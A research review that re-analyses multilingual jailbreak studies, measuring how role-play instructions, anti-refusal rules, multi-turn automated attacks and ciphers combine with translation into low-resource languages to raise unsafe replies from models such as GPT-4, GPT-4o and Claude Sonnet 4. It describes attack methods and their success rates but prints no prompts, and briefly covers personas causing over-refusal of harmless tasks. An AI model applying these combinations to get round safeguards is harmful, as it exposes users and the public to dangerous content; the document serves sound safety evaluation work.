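A role-play instruction usually pushes a model toward compliance much more strongly than a change of tense does. It tells the model to play a character who answers everything, often with explicit orders not to refuse. In 2023, researchers crossed such an instruction with translation and concluded that each strengthens the other's effect. Their rates support this for one of two models, and even for that model the extra effect of the combination is no larger in low-resource languages than in Chinese or Italian. Later results are mixed. Fictional and professional framings mostly have a smaller effect in Indian languages than in English, but a block of anti-refusal rules had little or no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in English and a large effect in Swahili.

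### MultiJail

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, collected 315 harmful English requests and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. Their dataset, MultiJail, covers three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). They tested the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4, both long since replaced. Each model received every request twice, once alone and once after the role-play instruction with the most votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. GPT-4 then classified the replies, translated into English, as safe, unsafe or invalid.

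In English, the instruction raised the unsafe-response rate from 0.6% to 72.1% for ChatGPT and from 1.0% to 28.3% for GPT-4. The table shows the results for the other languages.

| Model | Languages | Translation alone | Translation and role-play | Additive expectation | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | High-resource | 4.3% | 81.9% | 75.8% | +6.1 (3.6) | −1.4 (0.8) |
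| ChatGPT | Medium-resource | 11.3% | 81.5% | 82.8% | −1.3 (3.8) | −2.5 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT | Low-resource | 14.9% | 79.4% | 86.3% | −7.0 (4.0) | −2.9 (0.8) |
| GPT-4 | High-resource | 3.6% | 40.2% | 30.9% | +9.3 (3.9) | −0.8 (0.7) |
| GPT-4 | Medium-resource | 4.1% | 37.1% | 31.4% | +5.7 (3.9) | −1.1 (0.7) |
| GPT-4 | Low-resource | 10.2% | 44.8% | 37.5% | +7.3 (4.2) | −1.7 (0.6) |

The standard errors in brackets are based on 315 observations per cell, because the three languages in each group share the same requests. They are probably somewhat too large.

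Deng and colleagues based their claim of compounding on the comparison with English role-play. Averaged over the nine languages, translation raised the role-play rate by 8.9 points for ChatGPT and 12.5 points for GPT-4, which meets only the best-single rule. Without role-play, translation raised the rates by 9.6 and 5.0 points. The effects therefore add almost exactly for ChatGPT, with an average contrast of −0.7 points. For GPT-4, the average contrast is +7.5 points with a standard error of about 4, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

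On the log-odds scale, every contrast is negative, including GPT-4's. For GPT-4, translation into a low-resource language multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 12 when the request is plain, but only by about 2 when role-play comes first. GPT-4's excess in percentage points is therefore not evidence that translation and role-play together break a mechanism.

Deng and colleagues also give headline figures of 99% for ChatGPT and 79% for GPT-4. These figures count a request as answered if the model answered it in any of the nine languages, so the combination had nine attempts at each request, compared with one for English role-play.

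### Does the language gradient disappear?

With plain requests, both models became less safe as the language became rarer. This pattern largely disappeared when Deng and colleagues added the role-play instruction, and they guessed that the instruction dominates the model's decision.

That is right for ChatGPT, where the gap between low- and high-resource languages went from 10.6 points to −2.5. For GPT-4, the gap only shrank from 6.6 points to 4.6, a change well within the noise, though it nearly closed when measured in log-odds.

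In the results for single languages, switching from English to another language seems to have mattered more than how common that language is online. With role-play, ChatGPT answered between 80.0% and 83.5% of requests in eight of the nine other languages, compared with 72.1% in English. The exception was Javanese, at 71.4%. GPT-4's largest contrasts were for Italian (+14.6), Thai (+14.3) and Javanese (+13.7), one from each resource group, with standard errors of about 4. The most sub-additive result in the experiment was for ChatGPT in Bengali, at −16.5. ChatGPT already answered 28% of requests in Bengali without role-play, which left fewer for role-play to unlock.

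How well GPT-4 understood the task explains little of this. It gave invalid replies to 13% of plain requests in Javanese and 2% of those with role-play, possibly because the role-play instruction helped it understand the task. But leaving out the invalid replies lowers the Javanese contrast by less than a point.

### The instruction was in English

Deng and colleagues kept the role-play instruction in English and translated only the request after it. This is realistic, since an attacker could easily paste an English jailbreak before a translated question. But it adds a third change to the combined cell, a mid-prompt switch of language, that neither single-shift cell has.

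In a further test on ChatGPT, they translated the role-play instruction as well. The average rate over the nine languages fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the steepest falls in low-resource languages, so the interaction contrast changed from −0.7 to −23.0 points. Whether the effects of role-play and translation add up or largely cancel therefore depends on whether the instruction is also translated, and the description "role-play in Swahili" could refer to either setup.

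Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT didn't fully understand the translated instruction, which is plausible because the instruction is long and detailed while most requests are about a sentence. They translated the instruction with Google Translate, but poor machine translation can't fully explain the result, because when they replaced the human translations of the plain requests with Google's, the average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%.

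Selection could explain part of the fall. Users voted for this instruction because it worked, presumably mostly in English, so almost any rewording was likely to do worse. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern. An automated search found English texts that made Gemini 2.0 leak private data, and translating them into German, Spanish, French or Chinese made 74% of them less successful. The most successful texts tended to become less effective, while some of the weaker ones improved. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if language made no difference. A fair comparison would use role-play instructions developed separately in each language.

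*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tests more recent models in US English and Mexican Spanish, and reports that verbal attack techniques were less effective in Spanish. The overall rate of harmful replies, which also covers attacks using images, was 18.1% in English and 11.2% in Spanish for GPT-5, and 11.3% and 11.4% for Claude. Spanish is a high-resource language, so poor comprehension is unlikely to explain GPT-5's lower rate in Spanish.

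### Translation alone since 2023

The translation effect itself has become smaller in many commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They used only the 47 requests that machine translation preserved best. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

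Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023 and conclude that guardrails have improved greatly. But 83.49% was ChatGPT's rate for Swahili combined with the role-play instruction, and the rate for Swahili alone was 7.94%. Their results therefore don't show whether the combination has stopped working.

### Fiction and professional scenes in four Indian languages

Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest recent tables in *IndicSafeEval*. They used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful requests with six persuasion techniques, then translated everything into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi with Google Translate. Two of the techniques resemble role-play. "Misrepresentation" gives the request a creative or academic pretext, such as research for a play. "Priming" sets a scene first, for example by casting the model as a security analyst. Unlike in MultiJail,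 the framing is in the same language as the request.

Mondal and colleagues report how much persuasion adds in each Indian language, but they don't subtract what it adds in English. They publish the rates needed to calculate this difference for three small open models. Each difference has a standard error of about 5 points.

| Model | Language | Plain request | With pretext | Contrast, pretext | With scene | Contrast, scene |
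|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | English | 39.0% | 90.0% | | 88.3% | |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hindi | 33.0% | 80.7% | −3.3 | 73.0% | −9.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Bengali | 39.3% | 86.0% | −4.3 | 81.0% | −7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Marathi | 35.7% | 78.7% | −8.0 | 72.0% | −13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Punjabi | 61.0% | 67.0% | −45.0 | 61.3% | −49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 37.7% | 82.7% | | 79.0% | |
| Qwen3-8B | Hindi | 40.0% | 81.3% | −3.7 | 76.0% | −5.3 |
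| Qwen3-8B | Bengali | 36.7% | 81.3% | −0.3 | 81.7% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Marathi | 41.7% | 86.0% | −0.7 | 76.0% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Punjabi | 35.3% | 76.0% | −4.3 | 72.7% | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 27.0% | 72.7% | | 68.0% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hindi | 51.7% | 77.3% | −20.0 | 69.7% | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 57.0% | 66.3% | −36.3 | 70.3% | −27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Marathi | 63.7% | 69.3% | −40.0 | 70.7% | −34.0 |
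| Llama 3.1 8B | Punjabi | 60.7% | 66.3% | −40.0 | 59.3% | −42.3 |

Of the 24 contrasts, 23 are negative. For Qwen, the effects roughly add, mostly because translation alone has almost no effect on it. For Llama, the effects are clearly sub-additive, since a pretext adds 46 points in English but only 6 in Marathi or Punjabi.

The lack of headroom that Mondal and colleagues cite can explain only part of why Llama's gains were small. The additive expectation is above 100% for five of Llama's eight combinations and for both of Gemma's in Punjabi. A tenth of the requests concern political lobbying, and the models already answered 87% to 100% of those in plain form. But Llama's contrasts are also negative by 0.8 to 1.8 in log-odds, which have no ceiling. The independent-routes rule predicts 85% for a pretext in Punjabi, whereas the observed rate was 66%.

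With a pretext in Punjabi, Llama explicitly refused only 2% of requests. It partially answered another 23%, giving some related information but not what the request asked for. The unsafe-response rate excludes these partial answers, and counting them as unsafe would raise it to 89%. So at least some of the sub-additivity comes from Llama's limited ability to write a useful harmful answer in Punjabi. In a separate test on Punjabi requests about illegal activity, adding an instruction to reply in English raised the average unsafe-response rate across the six techniques from 69% to 82%.

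Translation errors probably matter less here. Native speakers rated 50 sentences in each language, and the average scores for preserving meaning were between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5. Scores for preserving harmful intent were slightly lower, and the lowest was 4.6 for Punjabi.

### Anti-refusal rules on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested stronger models on a related prompt. It combines a fixed set of rules that make refusal harder with a meaningless suffix, and has no character or story. Like the MultiJail instruction, it makes following instructions conflict with safety. They tested it in ten languages on six models, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. These are the results for the two proprietary models.

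| Language | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, rules | Contrast | Sonnet 4, plain | Sonnet 4, rules | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 15.0% | | 6.0% | 0.0% | |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 7.5% | −7.5 | 4.0% | 14.5% | +16.5 |
| German | 3.0% | 30.5% | +16.5 | 2.5% | 30.5% | +34.0 |
| Chinese | 5.5% | 32.5% | +16.0 | 4.0% | 45.0% | +47.0 |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 17.0% | +0.5 | 2.0% | 8.0% | +12.0 |
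| Turkish | 6.0% | 5.0% | −12.0 | 5.0% | 44.0% | +45.0 |
| Korean | 5.0% | 18.5% | +2.5 | 2.0% | 16.5% | +20.5 |
| Bengali | 8.0% | 82.0% | +63.0 | 1.5% | 13.0% | +17.5 |
| Swahili | 5.5% | 37.5% | +21.0 | 6.0% | 47.5% | +47.5 |
| Telugu | 4.0% | 38.5% | +23.5 | 2.5% | 16.0% | +19.5 |

Standard errors are between 3 and 5 points, so many of these contrasts are far too large to be chance. GPT-4o shows the pattern that the threshold hypothesis predicts for low-resource languages. Bengali alone added 4 points and the rules alone added 11, but together they added 78. The pattern also holds in log-odds, where the contrast is +2.5 (standard error 0.5). On a second collection of 520 requests, the Bengali contrast was larger, at +81 points.

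The rules lowered Sonnet 4's unsafe-response rate in English from 12 requests out of 200 to none, but raised it in every other language, which is a crossover interaction. If the rules had no effect, a drop that large in English would occur less than one time in a thousand. An evaluator who tested Swahili without the rules and the rules in English would have recorded rates of 6% and 0%, and missed the 47.5% rate when the two were combined. In the second collection, Sonnet 4 answered almost no requests in English with or without the rules, so the rules had little room to lower the rate, but they still raised the Swahili rate from 1.5% to 51%.

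Atil and colleagues observe that, in English, Sonnet 4 usually resists attempts to trick it with special formatting. Perhaps its training covered well-known English jailbreaks, and the resistance it learned did not carry over to other languages. That would also explain why results in Chinese and Turkish were nearly as bad as in Swahili. This explanation is speculative, though. Atil and colleagues also do not make clear whether they translated the rules along with the requests, and MultiJail shows how much that can matter. No native speaker checked the Swahili figures, unlike those for the other languages.

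Atil and colleagues conclude more broadly that jailbreaks reverse the language gradient, making high-resource languages more vulnerable than low-resource ones. They based this on ranking the languages within each model, but average success rates show that the rules only flatten the gradient. Plain requests succeeded 8% of the time in high-resource languages and 28% in low-resource ones. With the rules, the averages were 62% and 64%. Three of the four open models answered more than 94% of English requests under the rules, so other languages could hardly rank higher. The reversal is clearer for their other technique, which turns requests into logical formulas.

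### Different kinds of harmful prompt

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the CompositeHarm benchmark from 140 adversarial prompts and 140 "contextual" prompts about harms such as fraud and hate speech. They describe the adversarial prompts as including role-play and indirect requests. They machine-translated all 280 prompts into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and student reviewers corrected the translations. They then tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-32B on the prompts and used another Llama model to judge the responses.

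| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Shukla and colleagues conclude that translation weakens safety more for adversarial prompts than for contextual ones. That would be an interaction between language and prompt type, but readers can't check it because they publish no rates for each prompt type in each language. They report that Llama's rate on adversarial prompts often exceeded 45% in Kannada and Gujarati.

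The comparison is also open to doubt, because Shukla and colleagues mention that the contextual prompts mostly led to hallucinated or irrelevant replies and so contributed little to the rates of refusal and harm. If so, harmful replies to these prompts were rare for reasons unrelated to safety, and one would expect a smaller rise after translation. They describe the large "neither" category as a breakdown specific to Indian languages, but it is exactly as large in English as in Gujarati. The two halves of the benchmark also contain different requests, so even complete tables would not isolate the effect of role-play. That would require testing the same requests with and without role-play.

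### The missing cells

Nobody seems to have published a full two-by-two table for a persona and a low-resource language on a leading model from 2026, leaving aside experiments that chain translation and role-play as automatic rewriting steps. MultiJail has every cell, but the two models it covers are obsolete. IndicSafeEval has rates for plain requests on only three small models, and the rules that Atil and colleagues used involve no persona. For a current model, the missing figures are the rates for the same role-play in English and in the low-resource language, on one set of requests. A fifth cell, with the role-play instruction in English and the request translated, would separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of translation.

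Research on personas has the opposite gap. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how personas make models refuse harmless tasks. They asked 16 open models to classify texts as, for example, a Black person or a Muslim person would, and also varied the task and the wording. When the task was rating offensive language, personas raised refusal rates by 14 points for Llama 3 8B and 13 for Gemma 2 9B, while several newer models never refused. All the tasks were in English, and they list the prompting language among the factors they left unexplored.

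Their result shows that a persona can push a model towards refusing as well as away from it. A role-play prompt that mentions a sensitive group might do both at once, and translation could weaken either effect. Tests that use only harmful requests would measure only the net change. Adding harmless requests to every cell would show whether a model gives few unsafe responses because it recognises harm or because it is generally reluctant to answer.

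Such a test would also need human readers. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found fewer harmful answers in Igbo and Amharic than in Swahili, but many more off-target replies that were not refusals. Automated judges were also unreliable in the same languages. On replies from Grok-3, one judge agreed with the human majority only 60% of the time on average. Errors on that scale could create a false interaction or hide a real one if they are more common in the combined cell, where both the language and the framing make replies harder to judge.

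## Long conversations in languages other than English

Each turn added to a conversation gives the model another chance to fail, which complicates any comparison with a single request. In an Amazon study that combined longer conversations with translation, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects, in percentage points, for all six models. Accounting for the extra chances removes about half of the excess in Japanese, where it was largest. In a later study, conversations translated into isiXhosa and isiZulu were less effective at making models fail than English ones, but poor translation could explain much of that difference.

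### Amazon's automated conversations

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, tested four Llama 3 models, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+, all released in 2024. They started from 1,485 opening messages on topics such as self-injury and misinformation. People wrote 117 of these, 178 came from MultiJail, and two small models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, generated the rest.

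Mixtral 8x7B also played the attacker. It read the conversation so far and wrote the next message, until the conversation had five turns. The attacker worked only in English. Amazon Translate put its messages into Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi or Japanese and the replies back into English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the translated replies.

The unsafe-response rate in this study is cumulative. A conversation counts as unsafe at turn five if any of its five replies was unsafe, so the rate cannot fall as the conversation goes on.

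### The 71% and 195% headlines

The abstract reports that models are 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English, and show "up to 195%" more vulnerabilities in other languages. Both figures are relative to the first turn in English. The 71% figure reflects extra turns alone, while the 195% figure is for five turns in Japanese and so combines extra turns with a change of language. Showing an interaction would also require the rate for Japanese at the first turn.

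Averaged over the six models, the rate was 23.6% for first-turn English, 40.9% for five turns in English and 71.1% for five turns in Japanese. The effects would be additive if the first-turn Japanese rate were 71.1 − 40.9 + 23.6 = 53.8%. The paper's appendix gives a lower rate, 42.2%, so the effects are super-additive, meaning that the combined increase is larger than the sum of the separate increases.

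The headlines themselves leave out the two smallest Llama models. For the other four, the text gives 21% for the baseline, 36% for five English turns, 34% for first-turn Japanese and 62% for the combination. The additive expectation is 49%, so the combination exceeds it by 13 points. Singhania and colleagues write in one place that combining the two "adds the ASR gains" and in another that the effects are compounding. The second description fits their numbers better. (The 195% also comes from rounded rates, and the less rounded ones in the tables give about 190%.)

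### Every language and every model

The contrasts below use the six-model averages. The last column gives the share of conversations that turned unsafe later, among those that were still safe after the first turn.

| Language | First turn | Turn five | Additive expectation | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds | Later failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% | | | | 23% |
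| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% | 40.1% | +4.6 | +0.20 | 28% |
| French | 24.3% | 48.5% | 41.6% | +6.9 | +0.27 | 32% |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% | 45.0% | +8.0 | +0.27 | 35% |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% | 51.6% | +7.4 | +0.21 | 38% |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% | 55.6% | +10.2 | +0.32 | 45% |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% | +11.6 | +0.41 | 50% |

All the contrasts are positive on both scales. Spanish and French are the hardest cases for testing one axis at a time, because they look about as safe as English at the first turn and the gap appears only later. For Llama 3.2 3B, French added 1 point at the first turn and 21 points by the fifth.

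The appendix has an error in its rates for single models. For Mistral Large 2 and Command R+, the first-turn columns for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese repeat the turn-five rates, which would mean that no conversation failed after the first turn. A separate row gives each model's average for non-Latin alphabets, which despite its name covers only Hindi and Japanese. This row looks sound, because its mean first-turn rate for the two models, 34.4%, is almost the same as the figure obtained by working backwards from the six-model averages. The row can therefore be used to calculate a contrast for every model.

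| Model | English, first turn | English, turn five | Hindi and Japanese, first turn | Hindi and Japanese, turn five | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.4% | 58.8% | 56.5% | 90.9% | +7.0 | +0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.6% | 40.5% | 52.4% | 82.9% | +14.6 | +0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.8% | 58.4% | +13.6 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.5% | 41.5% | 33.2% | 58.9% | +7.7 | +0.22 |
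| Mistral Large 2 | 24.5% | 40.2% | 29.4% | 57.6% | +12.5 | +0.45 |
| Command R+ | 24.4% | 37.6% | 39.4% | 62.0% | +9.4 | +0.30 |

Because the rate is cumulative, the rise from turn one to turn five is the share of conversations whose first unsafe reply came in turns two to five. The contrast is therefore a difference between two proportions, which makes its standard error easier to calculate. The averages weight the four sets of opening messages equally, which makes them about as precise as an average over 900 messages, and the standard errors are about 2 points and 0.1 in log-odds. Given these standard errors, every model's contrast is clearly above zero. The true uncertainty is larger, because the generated messages imitate a small number of human examples. But the Japanese contrast is between +9 and +17 points in each of the four sets, including the human-written one.

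This is fairly strong evidence of a super-additive effect, and the effect remains when measured in log-odds, unlike the one in GPT-4's results on MultiJail. The gradient across languages also gets steeper when the second shift is added, whereas role-play mostly flattened it.

Some of the interaction could still come from the method. Mixtral reacted to each model's replies, so the later messages in a Japanese conversation aren't translations of the English ones, and a five-turn test isn't quite the same in each language. The results also depend on the judge. When Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average unsafe rate fell from 55% to 11%. Singhania and colleagues reviewed cases by hand and concluded that Llama Guard was missing many real violations. They don't report Llama Guard's first-turn rates, so the interaction can't be recalculated with it as the judge.

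Newer models need to be tested separately from older ones. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated eleven open-weight models, most of them recent, on single- and multi-turn prompts in Chinese and English. They found that models were less safe in Chinese and less safe over several turns, but report the two effects separately.

### Where the later failures come from

In the Amazon experiment, the average unsafe rate rose by 24 percentage points between the first turn and the fifth. The models refused the opening message in 29% of conversations, but only 6.6% of those conversations later turned unsafe, which accounts for about 2 points of the rise. Nearly all the rest came from conversations that began with a harmless answer and later turned unsafe.

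After an initial refusal, 5.7% of Japanese conversations and 3.8% of English ones failed. That difference is far too small to produce a contrast of 11.6 points. Japanese instead interacts with the attacker's ability to steer a conversation that the model did not initially refuse. Singhania and colleagues suggest that safety training consists mostly of short English conversations, which would explain the pattern, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

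### What a cumulative rate does to additivity

Suppose a model has no memory and gives an unsafe reply 5% of the time in English and 15% of the time in translation, at every turn. Translation always adds 10 points, so there is no interaction in how the model behaves. But the cumulative rates after five turns are

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% in English and 1 − 0.85⁵ = 55.6% in translation

and the contrast is 55.6 − 15.0 − 22.6 + 5.0 = +23.0 points. If the rates per turn are 40% and 50% instead, the contrast is −5.3, because nearly every conversation has failed by turn five in both languages. Counting over turns can therefore create an interaction of either sign.

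Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken some published comparisons of attack success rates to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. Comparing a first-turn rate with a five-turn rate has the same problem. The comparison between languages at turn five is fair, since both had five chances, but the effect of "more turns" includes the effect of trying again.

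One can roughly correct for this by treating safety as survival. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does so for conversations that include images, recording at each turn what share of the still-safe conversations fail. Only the first and last turns are needed for a simple version. Let S be the share of conversations that are still safe. If translation multiplies the accumulated risk, −ln S, by the same factor k throughout, then

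k = ln S(Japanese, turn 1) / ln S(English, turn 1) = ln 0.578 / ln 0.764 = 2.04

and the expected share still safe after five Japanese turns is 0.591 to the power 2.04, or 34.3%. That implies an unsafe rate of 65.7%. The observed rate was 71.1%, so an excess of 11.6 points over the additive expectation becomes one of about 5 points. Repeated chances can explain roughly half of the super-additivity, if one accepts this model of how risk builds up.

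This model is crude. If an attacker had a 23.6% chance of success at each turn, regardless of earlier turns, 74% of English conversations would end in a successful attack within five turns, but the real figure was 41%. Attacks succeed much more easily in some conversations than in others, and a language model that has refused once tends to keep refusing.

Reporting the rate of unsafe replies at each turn would help, because a cumulative rate also hides recoveries. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 500 three-turn conversations in which a seriously ill user asks for help treating themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, while the cumulative rate reached 71.6%. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 were safe again at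 the third. They also fixed every user message in advance. Translating such a script would keep the requests the same in every cell, which isn't possible with an attacker that adapts to the model's replies.

Longer conversations can also make each reply less safe. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had an adversary press three open models on two harmful requests and kept measuring after the first unsafe answer. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but only 15% to 44% were safe after about 50 replies. Having more chances to fail can't explain this decline, because each reply counts once. The exact numbers mean little because the study used only two requests, and it didn't vary language along with conversation length.

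### Human conversations in four African languages

Translation alone had little effect on most of the seven commercial models that Marx and Dunaiski tested in 2026. Multi-turn conversations had a much larger effect. They took 55 conversations from a collection in which human testers had broken a model's safeguards in English, translated the testers' messages with Google Translate and sent them to the models one after another. The table's second column shows how many of these conversations produced harmful content, averaged over the models. For the third column, human testers corrected the opening message and then improvised.

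| Language | Automated | Human testers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

If read as an interaction, the automated results point in the opposite direction from Amazon's. For single requests, English had the lowest harmful-response rate on every model. For whole conversations, translation lowered the rate by 27 points in isiXhosa and 24 in isiZulu. This would be a crossover interaction, in which translation slightly raises the rate for single requests but greatly lowers it for whole conversations.

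But the single requests and the conversations come from different collections, so they don't form a proper two-by-two table. Selection also favors English, because every conversation was chosen for having worked in English, and a translated copy could hardly do better. The script was also fixed, so a model that misunderstood the second message still received the third, whereas Amazon's attacker could respond to the confusion.

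Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, because they found more unrelated and nonsensical replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu, and they take the human testers' higher rates as confirmation. The English results make this hard to accept. English testers had no translation to correct and still gained 15 points, more than testers gained in isiXhosa or isiZulu, so improvisation and skill could account for the whole gain. The testers' rates may also be higher because they used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini, while the automated average includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven models.

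The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. The paper's conclusion gives 77.1% for human testers and 59.5% for automation, while its abstract gives 75.8% and 59.8%. The 77.1% is the average of five language rates in an appendix table. The table's rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu, 74% and 79%, match those of the most successful tester, although other testers had rates as low as 37% and 29%. Averaging the human column above gives 72.1%, which reduces the gain from 18 points to 12.

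Marx and Dunaiski also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success. Correlations that high are implausible for individual conversations with yes-or-no outcomes, so Marx and Dunaiski probably compared averages for a handful of languages. With four languages, even a correlation of 0.92 wouldn't be statistically significant.

### How poor translation can hide or mimic an interaction

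Poor translation hides an interaction when the model no longer understands what the attacker wants. This becomes more likely with each turn. If each message independently has a 90% chance of keeping its intent, all the messages in a five-turn conversation keep it only 59% of the time. A model with weaker safeguards in isiXhosa could then appear safer in long isiXhosa conversations, and the contrast would be negative for reasons unrelated to safety. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) warns that safety-trained translation models may also refuse harmful-looking requests or change their meaning.

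Errors can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe English replies and 4% of safe replies that have been translated. Under a cumulative rule, a perfectly safe model would score 4.9% in English and 18.5% in translation after five turns. The gap would grow from 3 points after one turn to 13.6 after five, a contrast of +10.6 points, which is close to the one Amazon found for Japanese. In practice the effect would be smaller, because a false alarm doesn't change the score of a conversation that is already unsafe. But an error rate measured on single replies would still make the problem look minor.

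Translation may also remove the word in the opening message that would have triggered a refusal, so that the model gives a harmless answer and the conversation continues. In the Amazon data, conversations that began with a harmless answer were the ones that later turned unsafe. This would raise the unsafe rate at the fifth turn while hardly changing it at the first, which is the pattern in Spanish and French. However, translation between English and those languages is usually good, so this explanation may not apply to them.

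Singhania and colleagues compared Amazon Translate with the human translations in MultiJail. The unsafe rates differed by less than 5 percentage points in Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali, and machine translation lowered the rate in Bengali. But they compared only first turns, and Arabic is the only one of those languages in their main experiment. The contrast depends equally on turns two to five, which have no human translations.

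For single requests, translation quality seems to matter less than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of commercial models. They used a statistical model from educational testing to separate a model's general safety from the difficulty of each request and each language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the remaining gap, which was specific to a given request in a given language. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations, and misunderstanding didn't explain the Grok results.

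The 1% is an average based on human translations, most of which were good. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 as poor or unintelligible. Translations with low ratings tended to get more unsafe replies than expected, the opposite of what Marx and Dunaiski inferred for isiXhosa and isiZulu. In one severe case, the translation turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up. A model has no reason to refuse that, and a judge comparing its answer with the original request could easily misjudge the answer.

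## Encoded requests, conversation turns, languages and images

Misunderstanding matters even more when a request is in cipher or in an image. A combination that badly weakens refusals may still produce few unsafe replies because the model can't read the request. Broomfield and colleagues measured comprehension as well as unsafe replies for some combinations. They found that ciphered replies and extra turns have additive effects overall, though perhaps not among the requests that the models understood. Their most super-additive result, for Welsh text in an image, is probably a scoring error. Better evidence comes from a 2026 test of requests scattered through long texts, where two shifts strongly reinforced each other in some models but not in others.

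### Changing structure but not meaning

The strictest standard that Broomfield and colleagues propose is that a safe reply to one form of a request should guarantee a safe reply to every other form with the same meaning. A model that met it would treat each request the same way in all four cells of a two-by-two table, so both single effects and the interaction contrast would be zero.

They ran two sets of experiments, all on models from 2024. One varied the number of turns in text conversations with eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The other varied language and images with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the results for ciphers and turns.

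### Ciphered replies over several turns

Gibbs and colleagues disguised each harmful request with a word-substitution cipher, which replaces key words with other words. For about half the prompts, they also asked for the reply in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They sent each prompt once as a single message and once split over several turns. They labelled the replies to 382 prompts by hand and left out the ambiguous ones.

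| | Unsafe, all requests | Unsafe, understood requests | Implied comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, ordinary reply | 21.7% | 22.9% | 95% |
| Several turns, ordinary reply | 24.5% | 26.7% | 92% |
| Single message, ciphered reply | 20.2% | 38.6% | 52% |
| Several turns, ciphered reply | 23.7% | 54.1% | 44% |
| Additive expectation for both shifts | 23.0% | 42.4% | |
| Interaction contrast in points | +0.7 | +11.7 | |

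The last column is the first column divided by the second. This calculation is correct only if the models understood every request they answered unsafely, so the values are slightly too high if the labellers disagreed in some cases.

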